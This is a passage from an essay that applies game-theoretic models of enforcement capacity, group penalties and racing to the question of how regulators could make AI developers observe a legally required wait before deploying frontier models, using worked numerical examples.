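| 6 | 29% | 0.86 | +0.14 |
| 9 | 20% | 0.6 | +0.4 |

Universal compliance and universal breach are both equilibria. A lone offender is certain to lose 3, so nobody breaches when everyone else complies. When everyone breaches, each developer has only a 20 per cent chance of punishment and would give up a net gain of 0.4 by stopping. A developer is indifferent when five rivals are in breach and gains by breaching when six or more are.

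A temporary shock can therefore have a permanent effect. Suppose a few weeks of unusually cheap computing power tempt some developers to skip the wait. If four skip it, they return to compliance when prices recover, because each has only three rivals in breach. If seven skip it, the other three join them, and all ten stay in breach after prices recover. The gains, the penalty, the evidence and the regulator's staff are the same as before the shock, and only the developers' expectations of one another have changed.

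This cannot happen in Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky's model, which has only one equilibrium because suspicion depends on relative breach rates. When enforcement capacity is limited, the chance of punishment depends on the absolute number of breaches. If the number of offenders doubles from four to eight, that chance halves for each of them, from 50 to 25 per cent. Better attribution would not help, since the regulator in the example already has perfect attribution.

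Bassetto and Phelan (2008), in *Tax Riots*, found this weakness in a model where a government audits households at random. They proved that the scheme economists would normally consider optimal also has a bad equilibrium, in which households under-report their incomes because they expect others to.

More capacity would remove the bad equilibrium. Jehiel and Leduc (2026), in *On dynamic deterrence in collective protests*, show that when all members of a group act at once, the share that the enforcer can punish has to exceed the ratio of the gain to the loss. That ratio is one third here, so the regulator would need to be able to pursue four cases. All ten developers would then comply, leaving no cases to pursue. Kleiman and Kilmer (2009), in *The dynamics of deterrence*, make the same point about crime in general. If offenders are deterrable enough, a higher chance of punishment can reduce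 the amount of punishment authorities inflict.

With two cases, a loss above 5 would also be enough. But severe penalties can hurt the punisher too. Bueno de Mesquita, Myatt and colleagues (2023) found in *The Punisher's Dilemma* that harsher punishment can increase participation in a protest, because it also hurts the government more and so makes it less willing to punish a large group. A government might be willing to shut down one frontier developer for breaking a pacing law, but it seems very unlikely to shut down seven.

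### How a small change in crime grows

The effect can be large even without a jump between equilibria. *A Simple Model of Crime Waves, Riots, and Revolutions* (Tabarrok, 1997) describes n people who each divide their time between crime and legitimate work, without panicking or misjudging the odds of punishment. Those odds fall as total crime rises, because police, courts and prisons become overloaded.

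Suppose one person's legitimate wages fall, and that person commits one extra unit of crime in response. This strains the police a little, so the others commit slightly more crime, which strains the police further and gives the first person a reason to commit more. In the case Tabarrok works out, each of n people responds to an extra unit of anyone else's crime by committing 1/n of a unit more. With ten people, the first person's increase grows from 1 unit to about 1.8, each of the other nine adds about 0.9, and total crime rises by 10 units. In general, total crime rises by n times the initial increase.

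That multiplier comes from an extreme case, because responses of 1/n are just below the strength at which the feedback would grow without limit. If each person responded half as strongly, total crime in the group of ten would rise by 1.8 units instead of 10. The model gives good reason to expect some amplification, but the amount could be almost anything.

Tabarrok uses the same feedback to criticise crime forecasts that are based on the number of young men and hold arrest and imprisonment rates constant. Such forecasts will underestimate increases in crime, and also decreases, because police have more time for each case when there is less crime. The model leaves out the possibility that voters will pay for more enforcement as crime rises. Tabarrok acknowledges this and replies that the public seems to react slowly. The legal scholars Oren Bar-Gill and Alon Harel have discussed several other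 reasons why the chance of punishment might vary with the number of offenders.

Where there are two equilibria, a short crackdown can also have a lasting effect. When the governor of Indiana sent state troopers to Gary, critics objected that crime would return as soon as the troopers left. Tabarrok answers that it might not, if they stayed long enough to move the city to its low-crime equilibrium. In New York, cleaning graffiti off a few subway cars at a time failed because vandals soon marked them again. Cleaning nearly all the cars quickly worked better and lasted longer. These examples illustrate the argument but do not test it, because Tabarrok does not compare either city with a similar one that had no crackdown.

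### Graduated penalties and extra capacity

*Preventing crime waves* (Bond and Hagerty, 2009) shows that imposing the maximum penalty for every breach, however small, can keep a crime wave going when a regulator is short of capacity. In the paper's model, the enforcer chooses its capacity in advance and cannot add to it when offences rise. It oversees two actors, sees imperfect evidence about both, and can investigate only the one that looks worse. An investigation always reveals the truth.

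In the AI case, each of two developers can comply with the 60-day wait, cut it to 30 days or skip it. Skipping is worth λ to a developer, and cutting is worth half as much. The maximum penalty is 10. If both developers do the same thing, each has an even chance of being investigated. Suppose that if one skips and the other complies, the one that skips has an 80 per cent chance. If their choices are one step apart, the worse offender has a two-thirds chance and the other has a one-third chance.

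When the penalty is 10 for either breach, full compliance is an equilibrium if λ is at most 8, and skipping by both is an equilibrium if λ is at least 5. Between 5 and 8, either can happen. Take a λ of 5.2 and suppose both developers are skipping the wait. Each gains 5.2 and expects to lose 5, which leaves 0.2. Now the regulator reduces the penalty for cutting the wait from 10 to 7:

1. A developer that switches from skipping to cutting gains 2.6 and has a one-third chance of losing 7. That leaves 0.27, which is better than 0.2, so it switches.
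2. The other developer now looks like the worse offender. Skipping would cost it 6.7 on average, and cutting would cost it 3.5 for a gain of 2.6. It complies.
3. The developer that cut the wait is now the only offender. It has a two-thirds chance of losing 7, so it complies too.

The lighter penalty ends the crime wave, and neither developer still commits the lesser breach. Bond and Hagerty prove more generally that if the group settles in its worst equilibrium whenever it has more than one, reducing the penalty for the lesser offence from the maximum has no effect at first and then reduces crime.

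If the group settles in its best equilibrium instead, a lighter penalty can do harm. With a λ of 7.9 and maximum penalties, both developers could be complying. If the penalty for cutting the wait falls to 5, a developer that cuts it expects to gain 0.6, and both end up cutting it. Bond and Hagerty find that this is the usual result when the evidence is poor. Before setting penalties, a regulator therefore needs some idea of which equilibrium its developers are in, and under a new law it would have little information about that.

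More capacity can also make the worst offences more common. Suppose the evidence is nearly perfect, λ is 16.5, the penalty is 6 for cutting the wait and 10 for skipping it, and there is one investigator for every four developers. If all four cut the wait, each gains 8.25 and has a one-in-four chance of losing 6, for an average net gain of 6.75. A developer that skipped the wait would gain 16.5, but it would stand out and be certain to lose 10, leaving 6.5. All four therefore keep cutting the wait rather than skipping it.

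The regulator then hires more staff, so that there is one investigator for every three developers. Cutting the wait now leaves only 6.25, while skipping still leaves 6.5, so the developers start to skip. The extra staff raise the risk of punishment for the lesser breach but not for the worse one, which was already certain to be punished. They also make full compliance easier to sustain at lower values of λ, so crime could rise or fall overall. Bond and Hagerty suggest that better evidence about whom to investigate is often a better use of money than extra staff, since it reduces crime without this side effect if the group settles in its best equilibrium.

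### Punishing in a known order

Kleiman's remedy needs no extra capacity. The enforcer concentrates on a few potential offenders, tells them so, and moves on to others once the first few comply. In the purest form of the remedy, the enforcer announces the order in which it will punish people if more of them offend than it can handle.

Suppose the regulator in the ten-developer example numbers the developers from 1 to 10 and announces that it will pursue the two offenders with the lowest numbers. Developer 1 is certain to lose 3 if it breaches, so it complies. So does developer 2, since at most one offender can be ahead of it. Developer 3 can work out that both will comply and that it would therefore be pursued if it breached. The same reasoning applies to each developer in turn, so universal compliance is the only equilibrium. This would hold even if the regulator could pursue only one offender.

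If all ten developers committed a breach, the regulator would still punish only two. A 20 per cent chance of punishment deters none of them, but certain punishment deters the first two, and once they comply, the next developers in line face it instead.

The enforcer still needs to announce whom it will punish first, even if the developers decide one after another and can see each other's choices. Kleiman's *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* gives an example with two people, Al and Bob. Complying with a rule costs each of them $10, the penalty for violating it is $15, and the enforcer can punish only one of them. Al moves first and knows that if he violates the rule, Bob will too, since each would then expect to pay only $7.50. So both violate. If the enforcer announces that it will punish Al first, both comply.

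The ten developers would behave in the same way if the regulator picked its two cases at random after all ten had acted. The first would breach knowing that the other nine would follow, and universal compliance would no longer be an equilibrium. This matters for frontier AI because developers release models at different times and watch one another closely.

*Rule Enforcing Through Ordering* (Sychrovsky, Desai and Loebl, 2023) applies the idea to traffic fines. In Prague, more than 100,000 minor offences lapse every year because the authorities run out of time, so many drivers ignore the fine. In the proposed scheme, drivers know their place in a queue, and the authorities start proceedings against those who have paid least. If every driver responds, then in the only equilibrium they all pay the full fine.

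Drivers would not gain by agreeing to ignore the fines and share the cost of any prosecutions. If some members of the group escaped prosecution, they would do better to leave and keep their money. If none escaped, each would have done better to pay the fine. These results come from proofs and simulations, so it is unknown how real drivers would respond. Kleiman cites the HOPE probation programme and a crackdown on drug dealing in High Point as practical examples of concentrated enforcement.

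### What the order requires

An announced order works less well if some offenders do not respond to penalties. Suppose each of the ten developers has a 30 per cent chance of breaching regardless, perhaps through carelessness. If the eighth in line breached, it would have slightly less than a one-in-three chance of being among the first two offenders, so it chooses to breach, as do the ninth and tenth. The first seven still choose to comply. If the regulator picked its cases at random instead, there would be one equilibrium in which all ten choose to comply and another in which all ten choose to breach. Announcing an order rules out both, which seems a good trade if a general breach would be dangerous.

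Developers that gain more than 3 from a breach will commit one whatever their place in the queue. If two of them are at the front, they use up both cases and the other eight can breach freely. If they are at the back, the regulator reaches them only when everyone else complies, so it can still threaten the other eight, though it would be awkward to explain to the public why the most determined offenders come last. Jehiel and Leduc reach a similar conclusion about protesters who do not fear punishment. A government that can recognise these protesters should reserve its threat for the others, and one that cannot needs to be able to punish more people than there are fearless protesters.

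The order must also be credible. A regulator that has promised to pursue developer 1 may later prefer to pursue a larger or less popular target, or to wait. Jehiel and Leduc study waiting in a model where protesters join one at a time and the government can crack down only once, on a limited number of participants picked at random. After the crackdown it can deter nobody, so it waits as long as the threat works. The first protesters know this and join safely. The threat becomes credible only when letting one more protester join unpunished would make each participant's chance of punishment too low to deter the next.

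More capacity to punish can then allow more offences, because the threat stays effective for longer. With a loss of 3, a long-run gain of 1.1 and an unlimited supply of potential protesters, up to four can join if the government can punish two people, and up to seven if it can punish three. A regulator that had the capacity for only one big confrontation with the AI industry might put it off for the same reason.

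The government can solve this problem by committing to punish whoever joined first, provided it knows who joined and when. Nobody then wants to be first. The government needs to be able to punish only one person, and it does not have to act quickly. This version of the order also needs no list of names, which would make it easier to defend as fair. Without the commitment, compliance by everyone is still an equilibrium, but so are other outcomes. For example, people might expect the government to punish only the fifth offender, in which case the first four would go free.

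Potential offenders also have to believe that the capacity exists. Lukyanov (2025), in *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap*, models a firm that does not know whether its inspector can carry out audits regularly. Suppose the firm thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the inspector can audit in half of all periods, and a 30 per cent chance that it can audit in only a tenth of them. The firm then expects an audit 38 per cent of the time. After three periods without one, it thinks the inspector probably has the lower capacity and expects an audit only 21 per cent of the time. Lukyanov shows that a long enough silence can lead the firm to violate even when a capable inspector is trying as hard as it can, though an audit that finds nothing can restore some of the lost deterrence. A new AI regulator would have no record, so if it started slowly, it could miss some violations and also encourage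 others by leading firms to doubt its capacity.

Finally, the regulator has to be able to pass over compliant developers with little effort. In the ten-developer example, it already knows who is in breach, so a compliant developer uses none of its capacity and the threat passes to the next developer on the list. If it needed a full investigation to find out whether developer 1 had waited 60 days, it would spend its two cases on developers 1 and 2 whatever they had done, and the other eight could breach without risk. Frontier developers are few and easy to name, so publishing the order in which the regulator would pursue them would be simple. It would be much harder to find out, without a full investigation, which of them had broken a pacing rule, and the evaluators that Amodei wants inside every frontier company could help most with that.

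## The view that violations can make others more cautious

One actor's breach can also make the next breach riskier for the actor who commits it. An enforcer that chooses its penalties in advance may gain a new reason to deter the other actors. A scandal may bring more inspectors for everyone. And if a penalty depends on what the whole group has done, each breach brings that penalty closer. Any of these can make breaches strategic substitutes, meaning that one actor's breach makes the others less inclined to commit their own, but the conditions for this are narrower than they first appear.

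### Punishment that the enforcer fixes in advance

Blame dilution emboldens the other suspects in Baliga and colleagues' model because the defender decides whom to punish after the attack, when it is too late to prevent it. If it can commit to a rule beforehand, it also counts the attacks that the rule will prevent. This gives it an extra reason to be tough on attacker i after signal s, which is proportional to

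fᵢ(x*ᵢ) × [πᵢ(s) − π₀(s)] × lᵢ

Here fᵢ(x*ᵢ) measures how likely attacker i's gain is to lie at its cutoff, where slightly more punishment would change its decision. The bracket is how much more likely the signal is after an attack by i than after no attack. The term lᵢ is the defender's loss from an attack by i, including the effects of the correct and mistaken punishments that follow, so it depends on how the defender treats the other suspects.

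Suppose an attack does 1 unit of damage to the defender, who gains 0.3 from punishing the culprit and loses 0.7 from punishing an innocent party. A signal points to the right suspect 60 per cent of the time and the wrong one 20 per cent, with no false alarms. At first the defender punishes either suspect half of the times that a signal points to it. The defender's loss from an attack by actor 1 is then 1 − 0.09 + 0.07, or 0.98. If actor 2 becomes more aggressive, the defender punishes actor 2 whenever a signal points to it and actor 1 only a quarter of the time. The loss from an attack by actor 1 rises to 1 − 0.045 + 0.14, or about 1.1, because the defender punishes actor 2 by mistake more often and the real culprit less often.

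The defender therefore has a reason to be softer on actor 1, which is less suspect than before, and a reason to be harder on it, because its attacks do more harm. Baliga and colleagues conclude that the complementarity "partially breaks down", so greater aggression by one attacker no longer always makes all the others more aggressive. This does not prove that attacks become substitutes. The new effect may outweigh blame dilution, cancel part of it or hardly matter, and in the example above the harm from actor 1's attacks rises by only 12 per cent.

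A cruder commitment would remove the link between suspects altogether. If a law required the enforcer to punish, with a fixed probability, whichever actor the evidence pointed to, each actor's risk would depend only on the evidence and not on its rivals' records. Breaches would then be neither complements nor substitutes. However, the enforcer would sometimes punish an actor with a clean record when an actor known for cheating was more likely to be responsible.

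Baliga and colleagues also prove that under the best rule no attacker attacks more often than it would without commitment. The best rule need not be harsher after every signal. In their example, a single attacker has an opportunity to attack half of the time, and the defender can receive two suspicious signals, one stronger than the other. Without commitment, the defender retaliates half of the time after either signal, and the attacker attacks whenever it can. The best rule is to retaliate three quarters of the time after the stronger signal and never after the weaker one. The probability of an attack falls from 50 to 25 per cent, and the probability that the defender punishes an attacker that did nothing falls from 12.5 to about 9 per cent.

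But the defender has to keep its promise even when it would rather not. Once the rule has deterred half of the attacks, even the stronger signal implies only a 50% chance of guilt. Without the promise, the defender would retaliate on that evidence half of the time, but it has promised to do so three quarters of the time. An attacker that expects the defender to break its promise will not be deterred. Baliga and colleagues mention two ways to make such a promise credible. One is a military doctrine that penalises commanders who depart from it, and the other is "pre-delegation", in which commanders may retaliate without asking civilian leaders first. The United States has handed many decisions about cyber retaliation to the head of its Cyber Command. A pacing law could do something similar by fixing the penalties and the standard of evidence in the statute, leaving the regulator little discretion.

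The formula also implies that an enforcer that can commit to its threats in advance should be extra tough on actors whose breaches are easy to attribute or who are close to undecided about whether to violate. These need not be the most aggressive actors. Such an enforcer would not let a notorious violator that nothing will deter draw its threats away from everyone else, as tends to happen when an enforcer follows its suspicions.

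### Alarm after a visible breach

A more familiar reason for caution is that a visible breach puts everyone on guard. Most deterrence researchers study how the expected sanction affects the crime rate. In *Crime Rates and Expected Sanctions*, Bar-Gill and Harel (2001) studied the reverse, how the crime rate affects the expected sanction. They found that the effect can go in either direction and vary greatly in size, and they built a model of deterrence in which the crime rate helps to determine the sanction.

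More crime lowers the expected sanction when it overstretches the police. It raises the expected sanction when frightened voters pay for more officers, legislators increase penalties or witnesses become more alert. Breaches are substitutes only if this reaction more than offsets the strain on enforcement. Suppose a regulator can pursue two cases and faces four offenders, so each has a 50 per cent chance of punishment. A fifth offender reduces that chance to 40 per cent. If alarm over the fifth breach brings enough money for a third case, the chance rises to 60 per cent, and all five offenders face a greater risk than the original four did. If the regulator gets no new money, the penalty would have to increase by more than a quarter to raise the expected sanction above its original level.

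Whether a response deters further breaches also depends on who bears it. Better monitoring deters because it raises the risk only for actors that breach. Suspending all frontier training for a month after a scandal would hurt compliant developers as much as violators, so it would not discourage the next breach. The threat of a second, longer suspension would deter, but only if another breach made that suspension more likely.

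The alarm caused by a violation takes time to have an effect. Until new inspectors arrive, the existing ones have more to do, so the same violation can first embolden other actors and later restrain them. A developer that expects much stricter supervision next year may even hurry to commit a violation this year.

Breaches can cause alarm only if people hear about them. A run of undetected breaches doesn't bring in more inspectors, but a false alarm can. The false alarm then discourages real breaches instead of starting a wave of them, though companies face more inspections for no reason.

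The training pauses of 2026 are poor evidence that alarm over one AI developer's misconduct makes others more careful, because OpenAI and Anthropic each paused after incidents involving their own models. Supporting evidence would have to show a developer changing its behaviour after an incident at a rival because it feared the consequences.

### Charging everyone for the total

An enforcer that cannot tell who broke a rule may still be able to measure how much damage the group has done. Runoff from farms is the standard case. An authority can measure the pollution in a stream, but it would be very expensive to watch every field, and rain and stream conditions also affect the reading. Segerson (1985), in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, which a journal published in 1988, proposed making each suspected polluter pay according to the total. If X is the measured pollution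 and M is the target, each farm pays

t × (X − M), plus a fixed penalty P if X is above M

When pollution is below the target, the first part is negative and the farm receives a subsidy. The authority can use either part or both, and it can set different rates for different farms.

Each farm pays on the group's entire excess, not on a share of it. Suppose one more unit of runoff does $1 of damage and t is $1. A farm that releases the extra unit pays the full $1, so it cannot gain by leaving the effort to its neighbours. If there are ten farms, the other nine also pay $1 each, and the authority collects $10 for $1 of damage. Segerson accepts this mismatch because charging each farm the full amount removes the incentive to free-ride. If the $1 were divided among the ten farms, each would save only 10 cents by preventing the extra unit.

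Of the two parts of the payment, only the fixed penalty makes one farm's incentive to pollute depend on how much the others pollute. Under the charge alone, an extra unit costs a farm t whatever the others have done. The fixed penalty discourages an extra unit only to the extent that the unit raises the chance of crossing the target. That increase is small when the group is far below the target, large when it is close, and small again when it is far above, because the penalty is then almost certain anyway. Pollution by one farm therefore tends to discourage the others from polluting as the total approaches the target and to encourage them once the total is well past it.

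An obvious complaint is that a careful farm pays for its careless neighbours and for bad weather. Neither the charge nor the penalty alone gives anything extra to a farm that does more than its share. Segerson proposes combining the two and giving such farms better rates. To set those rates, the authority needs estimates of each farm's costs, the damage from pollution and each farm's effect on the stream. A regulator of AI developers would need comparable estimates, such as how much each company's shortcuts add to the total risk, and would have much less evidence to base them on.

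Fishery managers already use penalties of this kind. *Group Incentives for Environmental Protection and Natural Resource Management* (Segerson, 2022), a review of such policies, describes managers who set a limit for a whole fleet and close the fishery if the fleet exceeds it. Hawaii's swordfish boats, for instance, had to share a single limit on the number of sea turtles they accidentally caught. A regulator can also threaten an entire industry with costly rules unless its overall performance improves. This threat is probably the closest thing to a penalty on the total that AI developers face today.

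### Laboratory tests of group penalties

Laboratory groups respond strongly to a charge on the total. *Exogenous Targeting Instruments Under Differing Information Conditions* (Spraggon, 2007) describes an experiment in which each member of a group of six chose a number. Higher numbers earned a member more, up to a maximum, but represented more pollution. Each member paid 0.3 for every unit by which the group's total exceeded 150, or received 0.3 for every unit below it. Whatever the others chose, a member did best by choosing a number 75 below their own maximum, and if all six did so, the total would be 150. Without the charge, everyone would have chosen their maximum, for a total of 600.

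Spraggon varied what participants knew about one another and whether they all had the same maximum. The average total ranged from 151 to 197 across the six versions, so the charge removed most of the pollution in all of them. Spraggon ran each version only three times, which makes the differences between them hard to interpret.

Individuals did less well than the averages suggest, because some cut too much and others too little. In the version with the worst result, the average total was 197, at which each participant paid about 14. A participant who had made the best choice earned 13.75 before the charge, and so would have made a small loss. Spraggon (2002), in *Exogenous targeting instruments as a solution to group moral hazards*, had already found the same problem when comparing four of these schemes. They could bring a group to its target, but none made sure that individuals complied,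 and people who made the socially best choice could still face "hefty fines". Spraggon (2003), in *Exogenous Targeting Instruments with Heterogeneous Agents*, found that groups of unequal participants could also reach the target, but with substantial inefficiency.

Fixed fines have a more mixed record. *Collective and Random Fining versus Tax/Subsidy* experimentally compared a fine for the whole group, a fine for a randomly chosen member and a tax with a subsidy. Neither fine got participants to play the efficient equilibrium, and those with experience of similar games cut pollution even less. The tax and subsidy did better, though participants had a slight tendency to cut too much. But Alpizar Rodriguez, Requate and Schram (2004), in *Collective versus Random Fining*, tested the same two kinds of fine on Costa Rican coffee mill managers and students, and found that both led to efficient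 outcomes in most cases, though less often than theory predicts. Inconsistent results are to be expected if a fixed fine leaves a group with more than one equilibrium.

Talking helps a group settle on the better outcome. Vossler, Poe and colleagues found in *Communication and Incentive Mechanisms Based on Group Performance* (2006) that fixed fines worked more efficiently when participants could communicate.

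Agreeing to the penalty beforehand also matters. In an experiment reported in *Cooperation through collective punishment and participation* (Duell, Mengel and colleagues, 2023), participants repeatedly decided how much to contribute to a common fund. They saw the exact total but had only unreliable evidence about what each person had given. Some groups could commit in advance to punishing all their members if contributions fell short of a target. These groups cooperated more than groups with no punishment and more than groups that punished individuals. Without the commitment, collective punishment did no better than no punishment. This suggests that a shared penalty is more likely to work if developers agree to it in advance than if a government imposes it on them.

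### A joint halt for ten developers

Suppose ten AI developers agree to halt all their frontier training if total computing power suggests too many breaches. The regulator does not need to know who is responsible. A developer gains 1 by breaching, and each of the ten loses 3 if the halt happens. The chance of a halt is zero with no breaches, 5 per cent with one, 20 per cent with two and 60 per cent with three. Each breach after the third adds 5 percentage points.

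| Rivals in breach (k) | Chance of a halt if the developer complies | Chance of a halt if it breaches | L × d | Net gain from breaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5% | 0.15 | +0.85 |
| 1 | 5% | 20% | 0.45 | +0.55 |
| 2 | 20% | 60% | 1.20 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 60% | 65% | 0.15 | +0.85 |
| 9 | 90% | 95% | 0.15 | +0.85 |

One equilibrium has exactly two developers in breach. Each of the two gains by breaching, but a third would raise the chance of a halt by 40 percentage points, and its expected loss from that would exceed its gain from the breach. Universal breach is also an equilibrium. When nine developers are in breach, the halt is 90 per cent likely whatever the tenth does, so the tenth does better by breaching too. Its expected result is then −1.85, compared with −2.7 if it alone complied and zero if nobody breached.

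The same scheme therefore makes breaches substitutes at first and complements later. If h(m) is the chance of a halt with m breaches, a developer with k rivals in breach adds

d(k) = h(k + 1) − h(k)

If the gain and loss are constant, one breach weakens the other actors' incentive to breach when each further breach adds more risk than the last, which makes breaches substitutes. If each further breach adds less risk than the last, one breach strengthens that incentive, and breaches are complements.

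The chance of a halt cannot exceed 100 per cent, so successive breaches cannot keep adding more and more to it. If a developer gains 1 from a breach and loses 3 from a halt, a further breach is unattractive only if it raises the chance of a halt by more than 33⅓ percentage points, and at most two breaches can do that. To deter each of ten developers however many of the others were in breach, the loss would have to be more than 10. The regulator could set a 40 per cent chance of a halt after the first breach. Full compliance would then be an equilibrium, but one careless developer could quite easily shut down all ten, and a false alarm could do so when nobody had breached.

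Segerson's charge avoids the ceiling because the payment keeps rising with the total number of breaches. If every developer had to pay 1.1 for each breach by anyone, none would gain by breaching, whatever the others did. But if nine developers breached anyway, the tenth would owe 9.9 even if it complied. A company that could not pay that much would have nothing more to lose by breaching, so the amount it could pay would become the new ceiling.

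The joint halt also harms developers that comply. In the equilibrium with two breaches, each of the two violators expects to gain 0.4, while each of the other eight developers expects to lose 0.6. A government reluctant to shut down seven guilty companies may be even more reluctant to shut down eight innocent ones along with two guilty ones. If developers think the chance that the government would carry out the threat is less than five in six, a third breach becomes worthwhile, and the only equilibrium is then one in which every developer breaches.

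A regulator can also threaten a group that has so far restrained itself voluntarily. Segerson and Wu (2006) studied polluters that face a tax on total pollution if they fail to meet a goal voluntarily. Whether meeting the goal voluntarily is the only equilibrium depends on how the regulator designs the tax and whether it can apply the tax retroactively. A retroactive tax makes polluters pay for early breaches, whereas one that starts only after the group has failed lets them keep what they gained in the meantime.

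Finally, if the developers decide one after another and can see each other's choices, the first two breach and the other eight comply. The third holds back because its breach would make it worthwhile for all the rest to join, which would bring the chance of a halt to 95 per cent. Open decisions thus prevent a general breach but reward developers for breaching first. Fisheries have the same problem, which Segerson's review calls a "race to fish", where boats hurry to take what they can from a limited stock before others do.

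Secrecy makes the race more dangerous. If nobody can see who has breached, several developers may each believe they are among the first two. With three in breach, each would gain by stopping if it knew about the others. With four, none would gain by stopping alone, and the remaining six would gain by joining. A developer that has already used a new model to build its successor can't easily undo the breach, so even if only three are in breach, the number may not fall back to two.

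## The view that AI developers break restraint to keep up with rivals

On the racing view, one developer's breach affects the others through competition, rather than through punishment as in the arguments so far. A developer that keeps its promise while rivals break theirs may lose customers, staff and investors to them, and this risk hardly depends on whom the enforcer blames.

### A gain that rises with each breach

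Suppose ten developers must observe the 60-day wait, and the regulator has none of the weaknesses described earlier. It always knows who broke the law, never punishes an innocent developer and has enough staff for ten cases. But it wins only 70 per cent of its cases in court. A developer that breaches therefore has a 0.7 chance of losing 3, whatever the others do. Its gain from breaching is 1 + 0.2k.

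| Rivals in breach (k) | Gain from breaching | Expected loss | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2.1 | −1.1 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 2.1 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| 6 | 2.2 | 2.1 | +0.1 |
| 9 | 2.8 | 2.1 | +0.7 |

A developer gains by breaching once six rivals do. Universal compliance and universal breach are both equilibria, as with the overloaded regulator, but better evidence and more staff would not help here. To eliminate the universal-breach equilibrium, the regulator would have to win more than 93 per cent of its cases or impose a loss above 4.

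The gain from breaching can rise with k, the number of rivals in breach, even if a breach becomes less profitable in itself. Suppose each breach takes 0.3 in business from every developer that complies and 0.1 from every other developer that breaches. A developer then gets −0.3k if it complies and 1 − 0.1k if it breaches, so it gains 1 + 0.2k by breaching. When all ten developers breach, each expects to end up with −2.0 after punishment. Each would have ended up with zero if all had complied, but a developer that went back to complying on its own would end up with −2.7.

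If most of the reward goes to whoever is ahead, the gain from a breach can also fall as k rises, which makes breaches substitutes. Models of AI races combine these two effects in different ways, and most also include the risk of a disaster that would hurt everyone.

### Two firms and a safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) studies when two profit-seeking firms would slow AI development to a safe pace without a government making them do it. The model has no enforcer or penalties, and it is always clear who did what.

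Each firm chooses a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which might represent the state of alignment research, rises at a constant speed s between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any moment, and the hazard, which is the probability of a disaster per unit of time, never falls as the distance grows. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Until then, a firm with capability A₁ whose rival has capability A₂ earns profits at the rate

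exp(αA₁ − βA₂), with α > β > 0

So α measures how much a firm's own progress helps it, and β how much its rival's progress hurts it.

If both firms race, their profits grow at the rate α − β. If both pace, meaning that they advance exactly as fast as the threshold, profits grow at s(α − β). Slowing down together therefore reduces each firm's profit growth by (1 − s)(α − β). A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses more growth, (1 − s)α, because its own progress slows but its rival's does not.

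Fudenberg and Koh compare these two costs with the "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give a race starting at the threshold the same value to the firms as the actual hazard does. When the effective hazard is below the lower cost, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. When it is between the two costs, both are equilibria. When it is above the higher cost, pacing is an equilibrium, but racing in every situation is not. These results apply to strategies that depend only on the firms' current positions.

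The table applies the model to one set of values from the paper: α = 2, β = 1, s = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3. The two costs are then 0.5 and 1. The middle columns give the value of each action as a multiple of the firm's current rate of profit. The column for a leader that slows down alone assumes that its lead lasts.

| Effective hazard | Both race | Both pace | Leader slows down alone | Equilibria |
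|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.400 | 0.333 | Racing |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | 0.333 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.400 | 0.333 | Pacing |

At a hazard of 0.3, both firms earn more by racing than by pacing, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma and would not sign a pacing agreement even if someone could enforce it. The public might still want one, because a disaster in the model costs a firm only its future profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about the harm to society.

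At 0.9, both firms would prefer to pace, but each does so only if it expects the other to. The paper illustrates this with a leader that has reached the threshold and a rival slightly behind it. The leader slows down, and the rival catches up. If the rival then slows down too, both are safe from then on. If it keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety. That is worth 0.340 to the leader, while racing from the start is worth 0.345, or 1.5 per cent more, so the leader does not slow down.

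The firms' restraint is complementary here because the rival's plans affect what the leader gains by slowing down. The leader gains lasting safety if the rival also plans to hold back, but only a brief respite otherwise. The rival's progress doesn't make the leader's own progress more valuable, since a unit of capability raises a firm's profit by the same proportion however capable its rival is.

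At a hazard of 1.2, a leader at the threshold slows down even if its rival never will. But firms already far above the threshold may prefer to keep racing even when the hazard is high, because they would remain exposed to the danger while waiting for safety to catch up. With a constant hazard of 0.9, two evenly matched firms in the pacing equilibrium wait only if they are less than about 0.06 units of capability above the threshold. An agreement may therefore fail because it comes too late.

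Faster safety research and more patient firms both make pacing easier to sustain. But when the hazard increases in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety research advances almost as fast as a racing firm. Progress on safety makes restraint more attractive, but it gives neither firm assurance that the other will hold back.

### Why hidden progress makes pacing harder

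Developers often have internal models more capable than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. In their model, rivals see a new capability only when the firm deploys it, which is also when it starts to affect profits and risk.

Both firms promise to hold a slower pace, and each will race forever if it sees the other go faster. A firm that cheats can race during the lag before its rival detects it. By the time the rival responds, the cheating firm has a lead equal to (1 − s) times the lag, where s is the slower pace as a fraction of racing speed. It keeps that lead for as long as both race. A longer lag means a larger lead, and beyond a certain length, a firm does better by cheating than by keeping its promise.

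In the example with a constant hazard of 0.9, firms can sustain pacing with a detection lag of up to about 0.61, where one unit of time is how long a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability. With a hazard of 0.6, the limit is about 0.09. Firms that see less danger need to detect cheating much sooner because the threat of a race deters them less. If the effective hazard is below the lower cost, no lag is short enough to sustain pacing. If it is above the higher cost, pacing is an equilibrium at any lag, but so is racing.

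With only two firms, it is clear who cheated, so the damage comes entirely from finding out late. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators, such as those from the nonprofit METR, could help by revealing internal progress before deployment. The evaluators Amodei has proposed could therefore discourage cheating even without government punishment, because rivals would respond sooner.

### Speed, safety and the number of firms

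Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, who co-wrote the attribution model, also co-wrote *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). The paper models firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of cognitive work. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI's arrival.

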